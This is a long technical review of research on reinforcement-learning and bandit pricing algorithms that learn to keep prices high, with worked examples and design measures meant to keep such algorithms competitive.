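| 0, 1, 9, 10 | Cooperate | 48 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 48 / 30 / 1 / 0 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | Cooperate | 1 / 50 / 49 / 49 | 13 / 2 / 0 / 0 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | Borderline | 0 / 0 / 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | Defect | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

The predictions fit well at a learning rate of 1, but less well for slow learners. At a rate of 0.05, logit agents almost never cooperated in the second row, where the theorem predicts cooperation, while ε-greedy agents almost always cooperated in the top row, where it predicts defection. The ε-greedy agents probably did so because one experiment no longer changes their ratings much. If an agent rates cooperation at 9 and defection at 1, and its learning rate is 0.05, it has to defect alone about 43 times before it rates defection higher, and exploration may end first.

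These results help explain why the two pricing studies disagree. Waltman and Kaymak's Cournot agents used logit exploration and, according to their 2006 report, a learning rate of 0.5. Calvano and colleagues used ε-greedy exploration and a rate of 0.15, and they suspect that the Cournot agents failed to learn an optimal strategy. Longer exploration might not have fixed this, since the agents in the 2006 theorem explore forever at a very low temperature and can still end up cooperating.

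Better learning may also explain some of the drop in Δ from 0.85, because the memoryless agents of 2020 tried each of their 15 prices at random about 16,700 times.

### What one period of memory makes possible

Agents that remember the previous period can sustain cooperation in equilibrium. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Bertrand, Duque, Calvano and Gidel, proves that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to this kind of cooperation. They learn win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. It is an equilibrium if exploration is rare enough and the discount factor δ is above (T − R) / (R − P), which is about 0.27 in the two-price market.

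The proof covers self-play, in which both players use the same Q-table. They begin by defecting in every state, and their starting values have to satisfy

P / (1 − δ) < Q(cooperate after both defected) < (P + δR) / (1 − δ²) < Q(cooperate after both cooperated) < R / (1 − δ)

The value for defecting after both defected must also start below the value for cooperating after both cooperated. The formula's three fixed quantities are the long-run payoffs from always defecting, alternating between joint defection and joint cooperation, and always cooperating. In the two-price market with δ at 0.95, they are 4.46, 5.58 and 6.76.

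Suppose the Q-value for the high price starts at 5.0 after two low prices and at 6.0 after two high prices. Without any exploration, learning then goes through three stages:

1. Both sellers charge the low price, and its Q-value sinks towards 4.46. Once it drops below 5.0, both switch to the high price.
2. After two high prices, they still prefer the low one, so they alternate. The Q-value for going back to the low price sinks towards 5.58. Once it drops below 6.0, they repeat the high price instead.
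3. The Q-value for repeating the high price climbs from 6.0 towards 6.76, so they never have a reason to switch back.

The agents never choose at random in this version. They try the high price because its starting value exceeds what they earn from low prices. The number of periods in each stage is roughly proportional to 1/α.

With exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the pair will very probably reach either win-stay-lose-shift or the alternating pattern of the second stage, provided the exploration and learning rates are low enough. The proof bounds how many random choices the agents are likely to make before each switch and how far one choice can move a Q-value. If both are small, random choices cannot disturb the sequence. In simulations with δ at 0.6, no pair learned to cooperate at an exploration rate of 20%, and cooperation became more likely as the exploration and learning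 rates fell.

The conditions on starting values are sufficient but not always necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest starting from the values an agent learns while both players choose at random. In the two-price market, these are 5.91 for the low price and 5.84 for the high price in every state. The 5.84 is too high to meet the first condition, but working through the updates by hand shows that the agents still learn win-stay-lose-shift.

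Self-play matters much more. Because both sellers read from one table, they switch to the high price in the same period, and neither loses money by switching first. Two agents with separate tables will usually switch at different times, and the one that switches first earns only 0.118. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on self-play. Separate learners can still reach the same strategy, as 41% of pairs did in the two-price market, but there is no theorem for how often to expect it.

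### When sellers take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, so each price lasted two periods. Each agent saw only its rival's current price and kept no record of earlier prices.

When sellers take turns setting prices, a rival's price cut is still in force at the seller's next turn, so the seller can punish it without remembering anything. Removing an agent's record of past prices therefore does little to prevent punishment if the agent can see the current price and move second.

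The market is simpler than the baseline. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and choose from seven prices between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller serves all customers, or the two split them equally if their prices match. Total sales are 1 minus the price customers pay. Joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where each seller earns 0.125.

The competitive benchmark in this market is a price cycle that economists call an Edgeworth cycle. One seller raises its price to 0.667, the two undercut each other to 0.5, 0.333, 0.167 and 0, and then one of them raises its price again. Petrol prices in many towns follow a similar pattern. Each seller earns an average of 0.061 per period.

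Klein trained 1,000 pairs for 500,000 periods. Of these, 667 colluded in the strict sense, meaning that prices were above the competitive benchmark and neither agent could gain from any deviation, however long. In 241 of the 667, both sellers charged the monopoly price. In the baseline market, Calvano and colleagues counted about half of their pairs as in equilibrium, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found almost none when they allowed for longer deviations. Genuine collusion may be easier to learn when agents have fewer values to learn, and Klein's agents each had only 49 Q-values, with about 185 random visits to each cell.

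After a forced price cut, the pairs at the monopoly price undercut each other for a few periods and then jumped straight back to 0.5. They jumped at different times, so the average over all pairs shows a smooth recovery that no single pair went through.

With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no pairs reached an equilibrium. Most settled into cycles in which prices fell gradually and then jumped, and average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. The same seller always made the costly jump while its rival waited. The rival was usually playing a best response and earned about as much as under joint monopoly, or more. The seller that jumped earned less and could have done better. In the theory of such cycles, each seller randomises whether to jump first, but a Q-learner cannot learn to do this because it always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

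### Longer and unequal memories

Calvano and colleagues argue that limiting agents to one period of memory may not restrict collusion much, because 225 states already allow a wide range of responses. This is hard to test because, with two periods of memory and 15 prices, each agent has 759,375 Q-values, and at the baseline exploration decay it would visit each one at random fewer than 0.1 times on average. If prices fell, the reason could just be that the agents had not learned enough.

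A smaller market makes the comparison easier. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, used Klein's market and settings but gave the two sellers different memories. An agent with no memory observed nothing, an agent with one period of memory observed its rival's current price, and an agent with two periods also observed its own last price. Siegieda ran 1,000 pairs for each combination and grouped them by where their prices settled. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published groups.

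| Outcome | One period against one | One period against none | One period against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 0.167 | none | 74% | none |
| Both charge 0.333 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| Both charge 0.5 (monopoly) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Both charge 0.667 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Price cycles | 30% | none | 5% |
| Average of the two sellers' prices | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Average of the lower price | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

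When one seller gets a second period of memory, the share of pairs at the monopoly price doubles, but the average price rises only from 0.42 to 0.44. Price cycles mask the difference because one seller in a cycle is often expensive, which raises the average even though customers buy from the cheaper one. The lower price in these cycles averages 0.30, so customers do slightly better than in a market where both sellers always charge 0.333. Siegieda nevertheless considers cycles severely harmful because their average price is close to the monopoly level.

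Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion, but the evidence for this is weak when one seller has no memory. Nearly three quarters of those pairs settled at a price of 0.167, which Siegieda calls minimally supracompetitive because profits are slightly above those of the competitive cycle. But 0.167 is the lowest price above cost, and both sellers charging it is a competitive equilibrium of the game played once, because neither can gain by changing its price alone. The paper's text also says prices are higher in this case than with equal memories, while its tables show they are much lower.

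The other 26% of these pairs look like failures to learn. If a memoryless seller always charges 0.5, its rival can charge 0.333 permanently and earn 0.222 per period instead of 0.125. Siegieda's equilibrium check would miss this because it compares an agent's choice with the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong, whereas Klein's check calculates the true best response.

Prices rise when one seller has two periods of memory, but the extra memory may matter more than the difference between the sellers. Siegieda did not test two sellers with two periods of memory each. When Klein let both sellers see their own last price, average profits rose moderately, but learning took longer and fewer pairs reached an equilibrium. Extra memory can also change who gains, as in the few pairs whose prices still cycled, where the seller with the longer memory earned 0.132 per period and its rival 0.059.

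### When agents cannot see each other's prices clearly

Calvano and colleagues assume that each agent sees its rival's past prices exactly, which they consider realistic for many online marketplaces. Amazon, for example, lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product automatically.

They also tested random changes in demand. In each period, the appeal of buying nothing rose, fell or stayed the same, and the agents set prices before they knew which. Δ fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with small changes and to 0.70 with larger ones. But the agents could still see each other's prices, so they could tell a rival's price cut from a drop in demand.

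Hiding prices would make this much harder. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and each serves 41% of customers. If the rival cuts its price to 1.66, the other seller's share drops to 33%. If the rival keeps its price but the larger of the two negative demand shocks occurs, the share drops to 32%. An agent that sees only its own sales can hardly tell these cases apart. It could respond to both with low prices, which would start price wars after demand shocks, or ignore both, which would let its rival undercut it.

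In theory, collusion can survive even when firms cannot see each other's actions. In a 1984 model by Green and Porter, such firms start a temporary price war after any sufficiently bad period. The threat of a price war deters cheating, but noise makes collusion less profitable because it sets off these wars even though nobody has cheated.

What agents can observe also affects whether they can learn to compete. *Reinforcement learning and collusion* (2023) analyses learning agents in a repeated Cournot market and shows that their long-run strategies correspond to stable points of a differential equation. Agents that base their decisions only on last period's market price can learn the competitive equilibrium. The paper also gives conditions on the agents' information and the market under which they will not learn it.

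Agents that can learn to compete may still not do so. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov trained Cournot agents that also saw the market price, and those that explored little cooperated more. A designer who hides individual prices should still give agents enough exploration to learn what undercutting earns.

### Deciding what to withhold

Klein suggests preventing collusion in his market by requiring sellers to set prices simultaneously without using past prices, or by barring their algorithms from taking rivals' prices into account. Both restrictions work only if agents cannot get the same information another way. Simultaneous pricing does little to prevent collusion if agents remember the previous period, as the baseline market shows. Agents that see only their own last price can also keep prices high, in some cases by learning to punish themselves for a price cut.

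Ignoring rivals can even raise prices. Klein cites Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) on pricing systems that estimate demand without competitors' prices. Suppose a seller in the baseline market raises its price from 1.473 to 1.66. It loses 37% of its sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 6% if the rival happens to raise its price by the same amount. When both prices rise together, a system without data on the rival's price will estimate that customers hardly care about price, and will charge more.

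A Q-table is a form of memory as long as learning continues. In the example from Waltman and Kaymak, neither agent can recall the previous period, but agent B still starts defecting in the period after A defects, because A's defection has lowered B's estimate of the value of cooperating. To remove this kind of reaction, the designer has to switch off learning before deployment. A memoryless agent in a simultaneous pricing game will then charge the same price in every period, whatever its rival does.

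Removing memory works best when agents set prices simultaneously, use ε-greedy exploration and train long enough to try every price many times. The designer can then check each trained agent by calculating what every other price would earn against its rival's fixed price, which takes 15 calculations in the baseline market. If another price would earn noticeably more, the agent needs further training.

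Limiting what agents can remember or observe about each other also prevents useful cooperation. If two agents fish the same ground and cannot respond to each other's catch, they have no way to make restraint worthwhile. If the same agents must both fish and set prices, the designer could let them see past catches but not past prices.

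## Choosing what each update learns from

A standard Q-learner updates asynchronously, which means that each period it revises only its estimate for the price it just charged. If it also knows what its rival charged and how customers respond to prices, it can work out what every other price would have earned that period and revise those estimates too. This is counterfactual updating, which many papers call synchronous updating.

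For an agent that has no memory and cares only about current profit, the asynchronous rule is

new Q(p) = (1 − α) × old Q(p) + α × π(p, r)

where p is the price the agent charged, r is its rival's price and π is the profit. All other estimates stay as they were. Counterfactual updating applies the same formula to every available price p, with the rival's price held at r.

### A market where the two rules part ways

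*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a market in which two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and each charges either 0.5 or 2. Total sales are 3 minus the lower price. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing, so each seller earns more at the low price whatever its rival charges.

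Suppose both agents start by rating the high price at 0.90 and the low price at 0.70. Neither explores, and the learning rate is 0.15. The two agents' estimates stay identical, so the table shows only one agent's.

| After period | Asynchronous: high / low price | Counterfactual: high / low price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 / 0.700 | 0.900 / 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.915 / 0.700 | 0.915 / 0.783 |
| 2 | 0.928 / 0.700 | 0.928 / 0.853 |
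| 3 | 0.939 / 0.700 | 0.939 / 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.948 / 0.700 | 0.948 / 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.956 / 0.700 | 0.806 / 0.912 |

The asynchronous agents charge 2 forever because their estimate for the low price, 0.5, never changes. The counterfactual agents calculate each period that 0.5 would have earned 1.25, and they switch to it in period 5. From then on, the low price earns 0.625 and the high price would earn nothing, so they have no reason to switch back.

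### Prices when agents ignore the future

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared the two rules in a market with 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. Two sellers offered identical products that cost 2 to make. Customers would pay up to 10 and bought from the cheaper seller. The competitive equilibrium price on this grid is either 2.03 or 2.13, and the monopoly price is 10. The agents had no memory and a discount factor δ of 0. They never chose prices at random, but they tried one price after another because their Q-values started between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of 8.

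The table shows the final prices in 100 runs. The third rule uses only the fact that customers buy less as the price rises.

| Updating | Lowest | Median | Highest | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 | 4,600 |
| Counterfactual | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 105 |
| Falling demand only | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 | under 500 |

Asynchronous agents end up at high prices because, as their profit estimates fall, high prices can lock in long before competitive ones. An agent abandons a price once another has a higher estimate, so its estimates fall roughly together. The pair locks in when both charge the same price and the profit from sharing the market exceeds their estimates for every other price. A shared price of 10 earns each seller 4, while a shared price of 2.13 earns each about 0.065, so the estimates must fall much further before the lower price can lock in.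 In one run, the agents' prices matched 22 times before they locked in at 8.89.

Counterfactual agents can't get stuck this way. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) proves that if such agents ignore future profit and their prices stop changing, those prices are a competitive equilibrium. While the rival's price is constant, an agent's estimate for each of its own prices moves towards the profit that price would actually earn. If another price would earn more, the agent would eventually switch to it. The proof does not depend on the form of demand, and it holds even if agents remember past prices.

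Random exploration was a poor substitute. Asker and colleagues let asynchronous agents explore for 10,000 periods. In the version with the most exploration, agents still chose at random 40% of the time at the end of that phase and had tried every price at least 48 times. Even then, the median final price was 4.15, about twice the competitive level. Adding sellers lowered prices more. Without random exploration, the median fell from 8.39 with two sellers to 2.84 with three and 2.13 with four.

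The price gap between the rules also appeared in other markets. With differentiated products, counterfactual agents settled at the competitive price of 2.53 and asynchronous agents at a median of 8.59. When sellers chose quantities instead of prices, the market price was 4.67 under counterfactual updating and 5.84 under asynchronous updating, compared with a monopoly price of 6.

One counterfactual learner can be enough to protect customers. When it faced an asynchronous learner in the market with identical products, both ended at a price of 2.13. With differentiated products, it protected customers only partially, and the median prices were 3.69 and 4.10. But firms have little reason to use a counterfactual learner, since Asker and colleagues find that a firm does at least as well with asynchronous updating, whichever rule its rival uses.

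### Using only the fact that demand falls

An agent that knows its own cost and sales can calculate limits on what other prices would have earned, because it would have sold no more at a higher price and no less at a lower one. The agent revises an estimate only if the estimate falls outside these limits.

Suppose an agent in this market charges 5, the same as its rival, and sells to half the customers. At a price of 6 it would have earned at most 4 × 0.5 = 2. If its estimate for 6 is 2.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls to 2.72. At a price of 4 it would have earned at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, so an estimate of 0.6 rises to 0.64. If the agent sells nothing at 5, it would have sold nothing at any higher price either, so all those estimates fall at the same time. These updates are why high prices rarely persist.

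However, the rule cannot break a high price that has already locked in. Two sellers that share the market at a price of 9 earn 3.5 each. The limit implies only that a price of 8 would earn at least 3, so neither has a reason to switch, even though undercutting would actually earn 6. The good results therefore depend on starting values high enough for the limits to push them down, which is an exception to the general advice to start with moderate values. With differentiated products, the median price was 2.89, but the highest was 9.60.

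### Prices when agents value the future

The clearly competitive result came from agents that gave future profit no weight. Asker and colleagues also trained agents with a discount factor of 0.95 and one period of memory, on a coarser grid of 25 prices where the competitive price is 2.09 or 2.51. Median prices were well above either level under every rule.

| Updating | Two sellers | Two sellers, with random exploration | Three sellers |
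|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 10.00 | 9.58 | 9.17 |
| Falling demand only | 7.50 | not tested | not tested |
| Counterfactual | 6.25 | 4.59 | 3.34 |

Counterfactual updating still lowered prices a good deal, and it worked better with exploration or a third seller. Asynchronous agents that remembered past prices but ignored the future had a median of 8.75, so most of their markup did not depend on the threat of retaliation.

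The calculation falls short because it covers only one period. In the two-price market with δ = 0.95, charging 2 forever is worth 20 to each seller. A price cut earns 1.25 at once, plus 0.95 times the agent's estimate for the state that follows. The cut looks unprofitable whenever that estimate is below about 19.7. Counterfactual updating gets the 1.25 right, but agents that keep charging 2 never visit the state that follows a cut, so their estimate for it dates from earlier in training. That estimate may reflect a real threat by the rival or a leftover error. Predicting the rival's response would correct the error, but it would not lower prices if the threat were real.

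Memoryless agents avoid this problem even if they value the future, so counterfactual updating still makes them compete in the games that Xu and Zhao study. Without memory, every price leads to the same next state. Each update therefore adds the same future value to every price's estimate, and the ranking of prices depends only on current profit. Counterfactual updating may not have the same effect in games with several equilibria. Xu and Zhao cite an experiment by Decarolis and colleagues in one such game, an auction with three unequal bidders, where it made the bidders compete less.

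The advantage of counterfactual updating shrinks when agents meet new partners. In another version of the market, Asker and colleagues found that the lower of the two sellers' prices averaged 9.08 after asynchronous training and 3.91 after counterfactual training. When they paired agents from different runs and switched learning off, the averages fell to 4.73 and 3.13. With learning on, the new pairs averaged 6.29 and 3.66.

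### How agents' mistakes become correlated

Lock-in explains high prices among agents that have stopped exploring. Banchio and Mantegazza show how high prices can also persist among memoryless agents that never stop. Their analysis replaces the irregular path of each Q-value with a smooth one. They let updates become more frequent and proportionally smaller until chance averages out, which gives a continuous-time approximation:

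rate of change of Q(p) = α × (probability of charging p) × [expected profit from p + δ × max Q − Q(p)]

Because of the probability in this formula, an agent learns about different prices at different speeds. With two prices and an exploration rate of 10%, it charges its preferred price 95% of the time and the other price 5% of the time, so it learns about the preferred price 19 times as fast.

In the two-price market, this can produce a cycle. While both agents charge 2, each occasionally tries 0.5 and earns 1.25, so its estimate for the low price slowly rises. Eventually one agent switches to the low price. The other now sells nothing at 2 and soon follows. Both then earn 0.625, and their estimates for the low price drop quickly. But they rarely try the high price during this phase, so their estimates for it stay close to 1, the profit each earns when both charge it. Soon both agents estimate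 that the high price is more profitable, and they return to it at nearly the same time.

Each agent explores independently, but its profit depends on both prices, so the two agents' estimates rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and it involves no threats.

The approximation suggests that ordinary exploration may not be enough to end the cycle. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas that Banchio and Mantegazza study, each player earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3.8 and the other player earns 1.8. When both agents start with the same estimates, they are certain to end up defecting only if the exploration rate is above about 67%. At lower rates, the starting estimates determine whether the agents end up defecting or in a mixture of cooperation and defection.

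Coupling can also lead bidders to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Two of the keywords were the advertisers' own brands and the third was neutral. Bidding on all three was always the best choice, yet in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand. This raised their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round, at the expense of the search company selling the advertisements.

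The remedy is to make the agent learn about all actions at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such an agent learns its dominant strategy, the action that is best whatever others do, provided the others keep trying all their actions. Counterfactual updating makes the speeds equal by removing the probability from the formula. While both sellers charge 0.5, the estimate for 2 now falls towards zero as well. Equal speeds would harm agents that share a fishing ground if catching as much as possible is the dominant strategy there, because under the same condition each agent would learn to do so.

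In principle, a designer could equalise the speeds without counterfactuals by dividing the learning rate for each price by the probability of charging it, but this quickly becomes impractical. With 15 prices and an exploration rate of 1%, the learning rate before division would have to be below 1/1,500 to stop a single observation of a rarely tried price from overshooting.

### Whether coupling causes the high prices

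Xu and Zhao argue that memoryless collusion appears as these cycles but isn't caused by them. In their model, the estimates can drift towards the competitive outcome while the cycles continue, and experimenting with unprofitable prices slows that drift.

They also tested the continuous-time approximation with new simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. It predicts more cooperation when agents explore less, but cutting the exploration rate from 10% to 0.001% reduced cooperation unless the gain from defecting alone was very small. It predicts that the discount factor δ has no effect, but lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 also reduced cooperation over much of the range. Reducing the learning rate α from 0.05 to 0.005 should make the approximation more accurate, but at the low exploration rate it made cooperation harder to sustain, contrary to the prediction.

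The likely reason is that the formal analysis starts both agents with identical estimates, which then stay identical. In a real run, chance gives the agents different experiences, and the differences can build up until both defect and rate cooperation so poorly that they seldom switch to it. At the lower learning rate, Xu and Zhao found that agents eventually settled on defection even when a lone defector earned only 3.87, compared with 3.74 for joint cooperation.

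These tests make coupling a doubtful explanation for high prices that last indefinitely. Coupling still describes how agents can keep returning to high prices during a training run of ordinary length, and its predictions matched simulations well at the original settings. Both theories predict that memoryless agents with counterfactual updating will set competitive prices in games like the two-price market, so the disagreement matters less to a designer.

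### Learning from stored experience

A Q-learner normally uses each experience once and discards it. With experience replay, it stores past experiences and learns from a selection of them. Each stored experience records a price the agent actually charged and the profit it earned, so replay needs no model of demand. But the agent may have earned that profit when the rival was behaving differently.

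*Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (Han, 2021) tested several ways of selecting experiences in the baseline pricing market, with δ = 0.95 and one period of memory. Ordinary Q-learners reached low prices more often when they updated from one randomly chosen past experience each period than when they updated in the standard way. But many runs still ended at high prices, and prices of 1.91 or more became more common.

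The effect looked much stronger when Han replaced the Q-table with a small neural network, which estimates Q-values for all states together. Each agent stored its last 2,000 experiences and learned from random batches of 128. After a million periods, agents charged between 1.43 and 1.63, most often 1.51, which is close to the competitive price of 1.473. They charged the same prices whatever had happened in the previous period, so they had not learned to punish price cuts.

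Han attributes the low prices to random replay, which breaks up the similarity between successive experiences that may help agents coordinate. But when the networks learned only from the latest 128 experiences, prices rose only slightly, to a little above 1.51, while standard Q-learners in this market charge about 1.78. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from replacing the table with a network rather than from random replay.

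A different filter fully restored high prices. Han had each agent store only the periods in which its rival earned at least as much as it did, assuming that firms care about their ranking. Both agents settled at 1.79, again without learning to punish. In this market the seller with the lower price earns more, so the filter discards every period in which the agent undercut its rival. The agent therefore never trains on evidence that undercutting is profitable. A designer should check whether the stored data still include successful price cuts.

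The low prices under random replay also depended on other settings. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of the usual 0.01, agents stayed close to their starting prices and ended at 1.67. When one network agent faced a standard Q-learner, it charged 1.59 while its rival cycled between 1.59 and 1.79. Random replay is worth trying if counterfactuals are unavailable, but it does not guarantee low prices.

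### What counterfactuals require

An agent needs to know its own cost, every rival's price in the same period, and a demand function that gives its sales at any combination of prices to calculate exact counterfactual profits. The designer of a simulation has all of this information. With 15 possible prices, counterfactual updating takes 15 profit calculations per agent each period instead of one.

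An agent can use a rival's price to update its estimates without using it to choose its next price. Remembering rivals' prices makes retaliation possible, so the safest combination is to include current rival prices in the update and leave past prices out of the state.

Sellers in real markets usually don't know the demand function. Asker and colleagues suggest estimating it statistically, for example from tests that show different prices to different customers. The estimate must account for rivals' prices, since ignoring them can itself push prices up. A seller that knows only its own cost and sales can fall back on the falling-demand rule.

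Auctioneers lose money when bidders coordinate, but they can help bidders learn to compete without revealing every bid. Banchio and Mantegazza show that in auctions where honest bidding is the dominant strategy, each bidder needs to know only which outcomes and payments its other possible bids would have produced. When a single item is for sale, the bidder can work these out from the lowest bid that would have won. Google already reports this figure to bidders after its display advertising auctions.

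## Using bandit and no-regret algorithms

Unlike counterfactual updating, a bandit algorithm needs only the profit from the price the seller actually charged. It estimates the profit from each price without tracking any state, so a memoryless ε-greedy Q-learner that gives no weight to future profit is a simple bandit algorithm.

Many bandits come with a performance guarantee based on regret. Regret is the amount by which a seller's profit falls short of what the best fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged:

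regret = (1/T) × [max over p of Σ π(p, rₜ) − Σ π(pₜ, rₜ)]

Here T is the number of periods, and pₜ and rₜ are the seller's and the rival's prices in period t. A no-regret algorithm drives this average towards zero or below, whatever the rival does. The formula holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores any retaliation that a different price would have provoked.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews how quickly regret can fall. The standard no-regret bandit algorithm is Exp3, the randomised algorithm that outperformed Q-learning in *Artificial Collusion*. With 15 prices, Exp3 is guaranteed to bring regret below 1% of the highest possible profit after about 2.8 million periods. An algorithm that also learns what every other price would have earned has the same guarantee after about 110,000 periods.

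### Low regret at high prices

Low regret does not guarantee competitive prices. Suppose two sellers with identical products and no costs can each charge 1, 2, 3 or 4. One customer per period buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if their prices match. In a competitive equilibrium, both charge 1 or both charge 2.

Suppose instead that both charge 4 in odd periods and 2 in even periods. Each earns 2 and then 1, an average of 1.5. The table shows what one seller would have earned from a fixed price.

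| Fixed price | Profit when the rival charges 4 | Profit when the rival charges 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

No fixed price beats 1.5, so neither seller has any regret, yet customers pay 3 on average.

Each seller could still do better by charging 3 in the odd periods and 2 in the even ones. Swap regret captures this by letting the seller replace each price it used with a different one:

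swap regret = (1/T) × max over f of Σ [π(f(pₜ), rₜ) − π(pₜ, rₜ)]

The rule f assigns a replacement to every price. In the example, replacing 4 with 3 raises the odd-period profit from 2 to 3, so swap regret is 0.5 per period. Researchers call the ordinary kind of regret external regret. An algorithm with no swap regret also has no external regret, but the reverse does not hold.

If neither seller has swap regret, high prices can't last in this market. A seller that charges 4 would always have done better with a lower price, so both must eventually stop charging 4, and the same argument then rules out 3.

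The difference between the two kinds of regret depends on how customers respond to prices. Bichler and colleagues calculated which outcomes are possible when neither seller has external regret. They found only prices near the competitive level in a market where sales change gradually with price, but much higher prices are possible when the cheaper seller takes every sale.

### Why many no-regret learners still compete

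Common no-regret algorithms would not keep alternating between 4 and 2. A standard version of Exp3 is mean-based, meaning it almost never picks a price whose average profit over all past periods is clearly below the best. In the table, a price of 4 earns an average profit of 1.0 while two other prices average 1.5, so a mean-based learner would soon stop choosing 4. Once both sellers have stopped choosing it, the average profit from 3 falls behind too.

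Bichler and colleagues prove that mean-based learners eventually choose only actions that survive this kind of elimination. In symmetric markets with all-or-nothing, linear or logit demand, the surviving prices are at or close to the competitive equilibrium. The proof allows for random noise in profits and for sellers that start at different times.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for all-or-nothing demand. Its bound on the time required contains a factor of about 10⁷⁸ with 20 prices, so the bound has no practical use. But in simulations by Bichler and colleagues, the mean-based version of Exp3 came close to competitive prices in runs of 250,000 periods.

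A bandit observes only the profit from the price it charged, so it has to estimate what every other price would have earned over all past periods. Exp3 does this by dividing each profit by the probability of having chosen that price. If it charges a price 2% of the time and earns 0.35, it records 17.5 for that price, and it records zero in periods when it charges a different one. On average, the recorded value equals the profit the price would have earned. Simpler bandits average a price's profit only over the periods in which they charged it, so their estimate can be wrong if their rival behaved unusually in those periods.

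### Bandits that experiment together

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, show how this leads simpler bandits to high prices in a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome depends on how often the two agents choose the same price in the same period, which they call synchronicity.

The two-price market of Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel shows the effect. Let h be the share of an agent's high-price periods in which its rival also charged the high price, and l the share of its low-price periods in which its rival also charged the low price. The agent's average profits are

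high price: 0.118 + 0.220h

low price: 0.368 − 0.145l

If the agents choose independently, l equals 1 − h, and the low price always has the higher average. If they always match, the high price averages 0.338 and the low price 0.223. When h and l are equal, the high price has the higher average once the agents match more than about 68% of the time.

Douglas and colleagues proved different long-run results for three kinds of bandit algorithm. They call the high-price outcome "naive collusion", by which they mean only that prices are high, since these agents cannot punish anyone.

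- Bandits that never stop choosing at random, such as ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate, never end up at the high price. At a 10% rate, two agents that both prefer the high price would average about 0.327 from it and 0.361 from the low price, so their preference cannot last.
- Bandits whose randomness fades sometimes end up there, depending on what happened while they explored.
- Identical bandits that follow a deterministic rule always end up there.

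The best-known deterministic bandit is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. It adds a bonus to each price's average profit, with larger bonuses for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Two identical copies choose the same price in every period, so neither generates data on what it would earn by undercutting the other. UCB's regret guarantee holds only if the profits from each price come from a fixed distribution, and they don't when the rival is also learning.

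These bandits average over their whole history. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners gave recent profits a constant weight, which may be why they could keep returning to high prices despite constant exploration.

Firms have a reason to avoid constant random exploration, the safest rule for customers, because it reduces profit forever, whereas the other two kinds of bandit eventually find the best action if they are learning alone. Small differences between firms may not protect customers either, since Douglas and colleagues found that high prices could survive even when two UCB agents broke ties differently or at random.

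Noise in profits can more effectively keep the agents from changing prices together. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) had two UCB agents compete in a market with linear demand, each observing its revenue with random error. Bichler and colleagues report that when the noise was small enough, the agents' price experiments became correlated and prices rose. With more noise, identical agents get different estimates, so one is more likely to try a low price while the other keeps its price high.

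Bichler and colleagues tested how far the problem extends beyond identical UCB agents by pairing UCB, ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and a practical version of Exp3. Thompson sampling draws a random guess of each price's profit from the agent's current beliefs and charges the price with the highest guessed profit. The tests used five markets, each with two sellers and 21 prices. The sellers had different costs in two of the markets.

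Only UCB paired with UCB produced clearly high prices, and those results varied a lot between runs. Every pair of different algorithms ended close to the competitive price, although UCB against ε-greedy stayed slightly above it. The high prices among UCB agents were also much less pronounced with more than three sellers. Bandits therefore look much safer than Q-learners with memory, provided that the sellers do not all use the same deterministic rule.

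### Sellers that leave their rivals out of the model

Correlated prices can also mislead sellers that estimate demand without their rivals' prices, as in the work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that fit a straight line to their sales data, charge the price that looks most profitable, and add a small random change to keep learning. Informed sellers include rivals' prices in the estimate, while oblivious sellers use only their own prices and sales.

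In one of their simulated markets, a seller's demand is

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price + noise

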